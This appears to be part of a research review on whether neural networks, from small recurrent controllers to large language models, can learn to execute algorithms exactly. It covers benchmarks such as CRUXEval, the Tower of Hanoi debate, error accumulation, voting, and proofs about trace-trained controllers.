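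The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that each written step moves into its own layer. With the number of parameters held roughly constant, wide networks with 4 layers succeeded more often than narrow ones with 25, and even single-layer networks sometimes succeeded. Counters modulo a prime number were harder to internalize, possibly because they can't be split into smaller counters. A network can run a counter modulo 15 as two counters, modulo 3 and modulo 5, and combine their results, but it can't do this for a counter modulo 13. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a transformer can represent counters that can be split more compactly, but they only conjecture that this makes them easier to learn.

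Proofs also show that transformers can absorb intermediate steps and still compute the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits exactly. Gradient methods cannot learn this task efficiently from the answers alone. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) arranges the steps as a tree. For 16 relevant bits, the model first combines them into eight pairs, then combines the results into four, two and finally one. Each of these four levels moves into its own layer, and training takes four stages instead of the 15 needed to remove one step at a time. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, which ends up correct on every input of the given length.

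In both proofs, the network has a built-in operation for computing parity, so training only has to find which bits to combine. The transformers in the counter experiments also had to learn the operation, and Tsilivis and colleagues believe this is the main reason those models failed on unusual inputs.

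## Large language models that predict what code will do

The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters and are trained on vast amounts of text and code. They can attempt the task from *Learning to Execute*, predicting a program's output from its code, without first being trained on millions of artificial programs. They now get almost all short programs right. They still make mistakes when a program runs for many steps, and since 2025 researchers have argued over whether the models haven't learned the procedure or have learned it but make errors in carrying it out.

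### The output of a short function

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built a test from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. A language model wrote the functions and inputs, and Gu and colleagues ran them to get the correct outputs. They kept only functions that a good programmer could work out in about a minute. Here is one of them, with shorter variable names:

```
def f(a):
    n = len(a)
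    for i in range(-n + 1, 0):
        a.append(a[i])
    return a
```

For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], n is 5 and i takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1. A negative index counts from the end of the list, so a[−4] is initially 6. GPT-4 answered that the function appends 6, 1, 3 and 1, which would be right if the list kept its length. But each append makes the list longer and changes which element a negative index refers to, so the function appends 6, 3, 6 and 6.

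In 2024 GPT-4 predicted 63% of outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The best open models got 44% when they answered immediately. Models that were better at writing code were not always better at predicting its output. WizardCoder, a version of Code Llama with further training on material from GPT models, scored 73% on a code-writing test, compared with 54% for Code Llama, but it was not significantly better at predicting outputs.

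### Training on recorded runs

A research team at Meta suspected that models learn what code looks like without learning what it does. *CWM* (2025) describes the team's response, the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions and wrote each run as text. Before every line, the trace lists the local variables, with dots for values that have not changed. In simplified form, the trace of the function above for the input [2, 6, 1] is:

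```
a=[2,6,1]                     n = len(a)
a=...  n=3                    for i in range(-n + 1, 0):
a=...  n=...  i=-2            a.append(a[i])
a=[2,6,1,6]  n=...  i=...     for i in range(-n + 1, 0):
a=...  n=...  i=-1            a.append(a[i])
a=[2,6,1,6,6]  n=...  i=...   for i in range(-n + 1, 0):
a=...  n=...  i=...           return a
```

The model learns to write the rest of such a text when given the code and the starting values. These texts show every intermediate state, as did the traces used to train the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, but they take far less effort to produce because the ordinary Python interpreter can generate them for any program that runs.

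To measure the effect, the team trained several 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. CRUXEval's input task tests whether a model can find an input that leads to a given output. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software.

| Training data | CRUXEval output | CRUXEval input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| With code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
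| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus records of coding agents at work | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on execution traces greatly improved output prediction but did not improve debugging and repair. Training on records of agents editing files, running tests and reading error messages did improve those tasks. These small models were not trained with reinforcement learning, so traces could still help more in a larger model with further training. The full model fixed 53.9% of the SWE-bench problems in one attempt, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the traces.

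The full model is also much more accurate when it writes steps down. On CRUXEval output prediction, it scored 66.6% when it answered at once and 87.7% when it first wrote a full trace. Reasoning in ordinary language raised the score to 94.3%, but took an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for the trace. The model also predicted whether small programs would ever stop running, and was right 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, did equally well, so this skill does not seem to require training on Meta's traces.

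### Longer runs and values along the way

Strong models score above 94% on CRUXEval, which leaves little room to tell them apart. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) presents a harder successor, with 400 cases drawn from contest solutions, textbook algorithms and a software library. Each case has a short run and a long run of the same program. Without running code, the model must predict the final output of both runs and the values of certain variables in the middle of a loop and just after it.

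One program updates a few counts at each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. It outputs 9 for the short input, 00110. For the long input, which is 01 repeated 501 times, it runs through its loop 1,002 times and outputs 251,502.

| Model | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
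| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

The first four rows are for models with reasoning set to high. On Python programs, moving to the long run turned 339 of their right answers wrong and only 26 wrong answers right. The extra steps could explain this, but so could the larger numbers and longer answers that long runs tend to involve. A model can also produce the correct output without following every step. In the example, m repetitions of 01 always give m(m + 1), so a model that recognizes the pattern can skip the loop. Asking for values partway through makes such shortcuts harder, which may be one reason for the lower scores.

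The library routine, which finds the minimum-cost flow through a network, was the hardest. The best result on it was 6 right out of 120. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or other newer models.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle makes the solution longer without changing the rule for choosing each move. A puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested whether reasoning models could write out every move. The models solved small puzzles, began to fail at seven or eight discs, and solved none that were slightly larger. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

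Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but accuracy did not improve. They concluded that the models are limited in following logical steps as well as in finding a solution.

Critics replied that some puzzles required longer answers than the models could produce. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs has 32,767 moves of three numbers each, which cannot fit into the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models were asked instead to write a short program that prints the moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Apple's study, did this for 15 discs with very high accuracy.

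Apple's revised paper drops puzzles with more than 12 discs but keeps its conclusion. On the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, the models typically made their first mistake within the first 100 moves, long before they ran out of space. Output limits therefore explain only the failures on the largest puzzles. The program test shows that the models knew the procedure, or at least remembered its code, so in the remaining failures they went wrong in carrying it out.

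The second objection concerned River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross in a small boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with a boat for k people, N pairs can cross only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had used a boat for three, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, and they removed those puzzles. But the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web. Small errors have little chance to build up over 11 moves, so the models may really have lacked a method.

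### Small slips over many steps

Errors also accumulate in language models, as Mannem and colleagues noted for puzzle-solving networks. If errors are independent and never corrected, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps correctly with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it would complete 1,000 steps correctly about 37% of the time. A low score on long puzzles is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule.

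*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which a model's chance of success falls to a half. If p is the accuracy on each step, that number is ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 690 at 99.9% and 6,900 at 99.99%. Models with these three accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

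Sinha and colleagues tested execution without requiring models to plan or recall facts from training. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then supplied words whose numbers it had to add to a running total. When models had to answer without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best in this experiment, fell from nearly perfect accuracy on the first step to below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on.

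Longer conversations accounted for part of the decline. To find the cause of the rest, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

With reasoning, models could also add up far more numbers in a single answer. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one error every 10,000 steps. These models are now more than a year old.

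Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate fits such results poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up as the task gets longer, and that the answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise level r and the number q of directions in which an error can push the answer. For q = 2 it becomes

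accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0004, it compares as follows with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 50:

| Length | Threshold formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 50 | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | 22% | 40% |
| 200 | 6% | 16% |

Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays close to perfect and then drops steeply, which can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts to three models. The formula usually fitted well but failed completely in one case. A version in which errors add up more slowly fitted about as well, so the data do not establish what happens inside the network.

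### Voting on every step

If the problem is occasional slips, error correction should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs into 1,048,575 separate requests, one per move. Each request started afresh with only the information needed for that move, much as each call in a recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter begins with an empty hidden state. The system repeated each request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also discarded badly formatted replies, since these often contain other errors.

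If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p = 99%, the chance of making a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues completed the whole puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that do not reason at length. However, people had decided in advance what counts as one step, and an ordinary program passed the result of each step to the next.

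Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy for two puzzles and measured their error rate at each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step with up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few, where taking more votes only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

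With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces per colour, none with 15 and 96% with 16. Accumulated errors alone cannot explain that pattern, because the 16-piece puzzle is longer than the 15-piece one. Different models also failed at largely different moves, so these moves were not hard in themselves. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then took another vote. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle up to 16 pieces and 80% of those with 17. Looking ahead probably helps because a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a little later.

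A single model can also keep a long computation going by itself. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The calculation took 196 tool calls. Exact tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. On the better of two hosting services, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code were entirely correct. Another 71 runs never produced one, although Pai and Xian had stopped some of these during development. Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. In several failed runs, the model lost its place and skipped from round 39 to round 48 of 64, an error that better arithmetic would not prevent.

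### Writing a procedure into the weights

If the procedure is already known, one can also set a network's weights directly instead of training them. For example, let s be the sum of the two digits and the incoming carry in one column of an addition. One unit computes max(0, s − 9) and another computes max(0, s − 10). Their difference is the outgoing carry, which is 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when s is 10 or more. The digit to write is s minus ten times the outgoing carry. These weights give the correct result for all 20 possible values of s.

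Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, automatically turns a program into a transformer that carries it out. The program must be written in RASP, a small language that mirrors a transformer's operations. The resulting transformer has none of a language model's other abilities.

Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Weight-Space Micromachines*, describes a way to combine the two. In 2023, he and his colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand and ran it in a loop so that it worked as a calculator or a simple computer. Setting weights by hand was too laborious to extend to modules for trained models. In November 2026, he gave this job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent ran a small language model, looked through its mistakes for a pattern that a small mechanism could fix, wrote that mechanism as weights, and attached it to the model. It kept the module if the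 score went up, then repeated the process.

The modules are added alongside the model without changing its weights, and the model's output stays bit-for-bit identical until a module switches on. A calculator module raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Other modules track states, solve logic problems or enforce format instructions. Some modules are not exact procedures. One that reads handwritten digits includes a small trained part, and one that detects mistakes and makes the model try again raised accuracy on school maths problems only from 52% to 56%.

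The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Without any further training, nine modules raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, from 41% to 55%. That is about what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved. Training with the modules attached did better than either:

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Reinforcement learning with modules |
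|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 68% | 80% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 54% | 60% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46% | 48% |

During this training, the model also learned when to use a module and when to ignore one that was broken. But the agent chose its modules by looking for mistakes on the same kinds of test, so the modules may help less on other tasks. They also worked on Qwen3-1.7B after Papailiopoulos refitted their connections, but helped only a little on a model with 4 billion parameters.

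## Exact learning of a universal interpreter from observed actions

A network can execute a procedure exactly if the procedure is written directly into its weights, but someone has to know the procedure first. Papazov and colleagues wanted to achieve the same exactness with gradient descent, using a network trained only on the observed actions of another machine. They chose this training data because of a 1967 theorem about the limits of learning from correct answers.

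### What answers alone cannot teach

E. Mark Gold considered a learner that receives examples of an unknown function one at a time, each an input with its correct output. After every example, the learner guesses a program. The examples eventually cover every input, and the learner succeeds if at some point it settles on a correct program and never changes it. It doesn't have to detect when this has happened. Gold proved that no algorithm succeeds on every computable function.

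For any given learner, the proof builds a function that the learner fails to identify. The function returns 0 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses a program that gives 0 for the next input. A successful learner must eventually make such a guess, because the function that is always 0 is computable. The function then returns 1 for that next input, goes back to returning 0 until the learner predicts another 0, and returns 1 again. Repeating this makes the learner wrong infinitely often. But the function is computable, since a program can produce its values by running the learner and waiting for its predictions, so a successful learner would have to identify it.

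Papazov and Flammarion (2025) proved in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that answers are enough to learn a narrower class, the functions computable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A time limit lets the learner reject a candidate program that runs too long. Without one, it could not tell a slow program from one that will never stop. Addition and multiplication take polynomial time, so Gold's theorem does not explain why Neural GPUs failed to learn them exactly.

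A learner that also knows roughly how long each answer took to compute can identify any function that a Turing machine can compute. Papazov and Flammarion give the example of a robot that types inputs into a terminal and times the replies. A record of the machine's actions is more informative than timing because it gives the exact number of steps and what happened at each. However, the learners in these proofs search through all possible machines, starting with the smallest, and the number of machines grows faster than exponentially with their size. Papazov and colleagues replaced this search with gradient descent.

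### Watching the chalk

The training examples come from an expert, a small hand-written machine that moves around an unbounded grid of symbols. At each step it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, then moves one cell or stops. The learner sees what the expert reads and writes and where it moves, but not its internal state. Papazov and colleagues compare this to students watching a teacher write on a blackboard without knowing what the teacher is thinking.

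The expert for binary addition has 11 internal states and needs 26 actions to work out 1 + 1 = 10. These are eight of them:

| Step | Reads | Writes | Moves | Hidden from the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | right | Looking for the end of the second number |
| 8 | blank | blank | left | Looking for the end of the second number |
| 9 | 1 | blank | down | Picking up the last digit |
| 10 | blank | blank | left | Holding a 1 |
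| 11 | blank | blank | left | Holding a 1 |
| 12 | + | + | up | Holding a 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 0 | left | Holding a 1 |
| 14 | blank | 1 | down | Carrying a 1 |

The plus sign at step 12 is a marker the expert placed earlier under the column it is working on. At steps 7, 9 and 13, the expert reads a 1 and takes a different action each time. To predict these actions, the learner must infer that the expert is in different states, which the trace doesn't label.

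The learner is a controller with a hidden state h, a list of d numbers. When it reads the symbol xₜ, it computes

hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁, ŝₜ = B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁ and m̂ₜ = C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁.

Each symbol has its own matrices A, B and C. The list ŝ has a score for every symbol the controller could write, and m̂ has one for every move. The controller takes the highest-scoring option from each. Papazov and colleagues call this network a differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST), after the finite-state transducer, a machine with a fixed number of states that produces an output for every symbol it reads.

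Such a network can use 11 hidden numbers, one for each state, to copy an 11-state expert. The number for the current state is 1 and the rest are 0. At step 13, the 1 is in the position for "holding a 1". Multiplying by A[1] moves it to the position for "carrying a 1", while B[1] gives the highest score to writing 0 and C[1] to moving left. Training doesn't have to find this arrangement, because infinitely many other sets of matrices produce the same actions.

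The training loss is

L = (1/2T) Σₜ (‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖² + ‖m̂ₜ − mₜ‖²),

where T is the number of steps, and s and m have a 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for everything else. Like the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, the controller needs no differentiable relaxation, so it can work with an ordinary grid, which can grow without any change to the network.

### Fifty million correct actions

Papazov and colleagues trained controllers on four arithmetic tasks, with nine training schedules for each. The last column shows how many of the nine runs passed every test at the length shown.

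| Task | Parameters | Traces | Digits in training | Digits in test | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | Up to 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | Up to 3 | 5,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | Up to 5 | 1,000 | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | Up to 5 | 1,000 | 2 of 9 |

The tests used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. Neural GPUs had failed on inputs of this second kind. A single wrong action counted as a failure. The addition expert moves back and forth for every digit, so adding two 5,000-digit numbers that are all nines takes 50,070,010 actions. A controller that made one random error per ten million actions would fail on that sum more than 99% of the time.

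The structured tests again caught failures that the random ones missed. All nine binary addition controllers passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits.

Two ordinary types of recurrent network, trained on the same numbers of traces, also reached the test limits on both binary tasks. The results therefore seem to depend more on the traces and the external grid than on the design of the DFST.

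The short traces fit more than one rule. Papazov and colleagues built an incorrect adding machine with 14 states that counts the digits of the first number and stops if it finds a fourth. It takes the same actions as the expert on every sum of numbers with up to three digits, but on 1111 + 1 it stops at the fourth step. A second version of the DFST, with 22 or 33 hidden numbers, was large enough to represent this incorrect machine, but five of its six runs still passed the 5,000-digit tests. Nobody yet knows what in the network's design, its starting values or gradient descent favours rules that keep working on longer inputs.

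### One controller for many programs

The most ambitious task was to learn a universal interpreter, a machine that can run any program written on the grid. The programs are Turing machines, each a table of rules for reading and changing a tape. One rule might be: in state 0, on reading a 1, write 0, move right and go to state 2. For a machine with three states, this becomes a row of eight cells:

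```
1  (blank)  L  0  S  0  0  R
```

The first cell contains the symbol to look for. L and S stand for the states 0 and 2, and the last two cells contain the symbol to write and the direction to move. The zeros on either side of the S separate the parts of the rule. The tape is in a row below the program.

The expert interpreter has 15 states and three movable bookmarks that it can jump to. For each step of the program, it bookmarks its place on the tape, jumps to the rules for the current state and finds the one for the symbol it has just read. It then compares state codes one symbol at a time to find the rules for the next state. Finally, it jumps back to the tape, writes the new symbol and moves.

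A controller with 4,335 parameters learned a universal interpreter from 75 traces of five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols. One program checked parity, and another shifted a word one place to the left. The controller then ran these five programs and five new ones, including copying and reversing a word, without a wrong action on inputs of 500 symbols, the longest tested. The longest run took 15,316,822 actions. One of the test programs had 2,001 states, compared with at most 21 in training.

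An interpreter does much the same thing whatever the program, so a controller that has learned to find a rule and apply it needs no new skill to run an unseen program. But the controller had to infer these operations from visible actions, and it did not succeed in every training run. All three runs with 500,000 training updates reached the limit on all ten programs, while the three with 250,000 updates failed on one or two.

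### From the network to a proof

Passing tests, however long, does not prove that a controller is exact. Papazov and colleagues showed that no algorithm can calculate, for any two grid machines, a length such that if the machines agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. Their proof uses two machines that simulate a third program for as many steps as the input has symbols, and that act differently only if the program stops within that time. If we could calculate a sufficient test length, we could decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

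A proof therefore has to use the structure of the particular controller. The trained network is too complicated to analyze directly, since even 11 numbers of 32 bits each can take about 10¹⁰⁶ combinations of values. Papazov and colleagues first extract a much smaller machine from the network. They run the network on sample inputs, record its hidden states and group nearby ones. Each group becomes one state of the new machine, and the recorded steps give its rules. If hidden states in the same group require different actions on the same symbol, the researchers halve the distance that counts as close and start again. For binary addition, they used 100 runs and obtained a machine with 22 states after merging equivalent ones, twice as many as the expert has.

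The second version of the DFST makes extraction simpler. It applies a softmax to each column of A, B and C, so that the entries are probabilities. Extra training adds a penalty of 1 − Σp² for each column. The penalty falls from 0.5 when two options are equally likely to 0.18 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero when one option has probability 1. Once almost all the probability in each column is on one option, choosing the largest entry in each column gives the discrete machine. This version worked on the binary tasks and the interpreter but could not fit even very small decimal training sets.

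The proof for binary addition divides the expert's run into 27 phases, such as "transport a one to the left" and "propagate a carry", and matches each phase with one or more states of the extracted machine. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, both machines must write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching states. For the 22-state machine, that takes only 50 checks. The rest of the proof shows that the phases cover every possible sum. After the expert has processed k digits of the second number, the grid always holds

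a + Σ bⱼ 2ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

where a is the first number and bⱼ the digits of the second, starting from the right. By induction, the two machines agree at every step, however long the numbers are. Cai and colleagues had also reduced correctness to finitely many checks, but their traces marked where each subprogram began and ended.

Eight such proofs cover all four arithmetic tasks and the interpreter. Decimal multiplication needed the most work, with 207 phases and 1,509 checks. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified them, and a program checks the finite parts. The proofs also revealed that one of the two extracted interpreters has no rule for starting on an empty tape, so its theorem covers only non-empty inputs.

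### What remains unproved about the network

The eight proofs are about the extracted machines. To apply them to the trained networks, Papazov and colleagues need an assumption about the networks' hidden states, which could drift over a long run because of rounding errors.

For the first extraction method, they assume that further runs would never change the extracted machine. The evidence for this varies. For binary addition, the machine stopped changing at the fourth of 100 runs, but for decimal multiplication it was still changing at run 1,870 of 2,000. For the softmax version, the assumption is that the hidden state always stays within some distance ε of a list with a single 1. If μ is the smallest lead of the right action over any other when the hidden state is exact, and rounding changes each score by at most ρ, the network always chooses correctly provided that

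ε + 2ρ < μ.

After the extra training, each column has nearly all of its probability on one option, so μ is close to 1 and leaves plenty of room for error. But nobody has proved that the hidden state stays close enough in a run of unlimited length. A user who needs a guarantee can run the extracted machine instead of the network.

### Hand-made experts and a hardness theorem

Producing the traces requires a working algorithm, as it does for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. People wrote all five experts, including one with 108 states for decimal multiplication, and none of the traces came from recordings of people. Such recordings would also have to show which symbol a person was looking at before each action. Papazov and Flammarion reply that people are quite good at telling where others are looking, but the experiments do not test this.

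The tasks are also small. The largest alphabet has 12 symbols, the controller reads one cell at a time, and the inputs contain no noise. However, the trainer doesn't need to know how many states the expert has. For binary addition, networks with 8, 14 and 17 hidden numbers did as well as the one with 11, and only the one with 5 did worse.

A theorem by Papazov and Flammarion limits how far the method can extend. No learner can identify every grid machine from traces whose number and length grow only polynomially with the machine's number of states. A small machine may use one of its rules only on extremely long inputs, so shorter traces don't reveal that rule. Arithmetic is far easier than this worst case because short sums already use all of the expert's rules. But Papazov and colleagues have no general way to tell in advance which procedures are easy, and a small random training set can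 miss a rule even in an easy one.

### Exactness in very wide networks

Papazov and colleagues verify a controller after training, which does not guarantee that the next training run will succeed. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee about training itself. They studied two-layer networks in the infinite-width limit, where a formula called the neural tangent kernel predicts the result of gradient descent. A single network's output still varies with its random starting weights, but averaging the outputs of enough networks and rounding gets every bit right with high probability.

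Their theorem covers binary addition, binary multiplication, and an instruction that subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different instruction if the result is negative. Repeating this instruction can carry out any computation, given enough memory. Each training example is a template that isolates one rule for a few bits, so the examples reveal more of the algorithm than an expert's visible actions do.

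The memory size is fixed before training. The input has separate blocks of bits for each instruction and memory cell, and its length grows roughly as ℓ log ℓ for ℓ cells. According to Papazov and colleagues, adding memory therefore requires retraining, whereas their controller keeps its weights as the grid grows. They also note that the 2025 experiments trained networks only to rearrange bits, because arithmetic would have required too many networks.

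### A network with 432 parameters and no full explanation

*AlgZoo* (2026) is evidence that small trained networks can be hard to understand, even though a machine with a few dozen states can be extracted from one. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, which is unrelated to the ARC puzzles, and collects recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a 432-parameter recurrent network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, but could not fully explain it.

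The interpreter controller has ten times as many parameters, but Papazov and colleagues had several advantages. Their networks read a few distinct symbols instead of arbitrary numbers, and training on traces pushed each network to follow an algorithm the researchers already knew. The proofs also meet a different standard, since they establish what the extracted machine does on every input but don't explain how the network's weights produce that behaviour. The *AlgZoo* researchers think that fully understanding networks with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.
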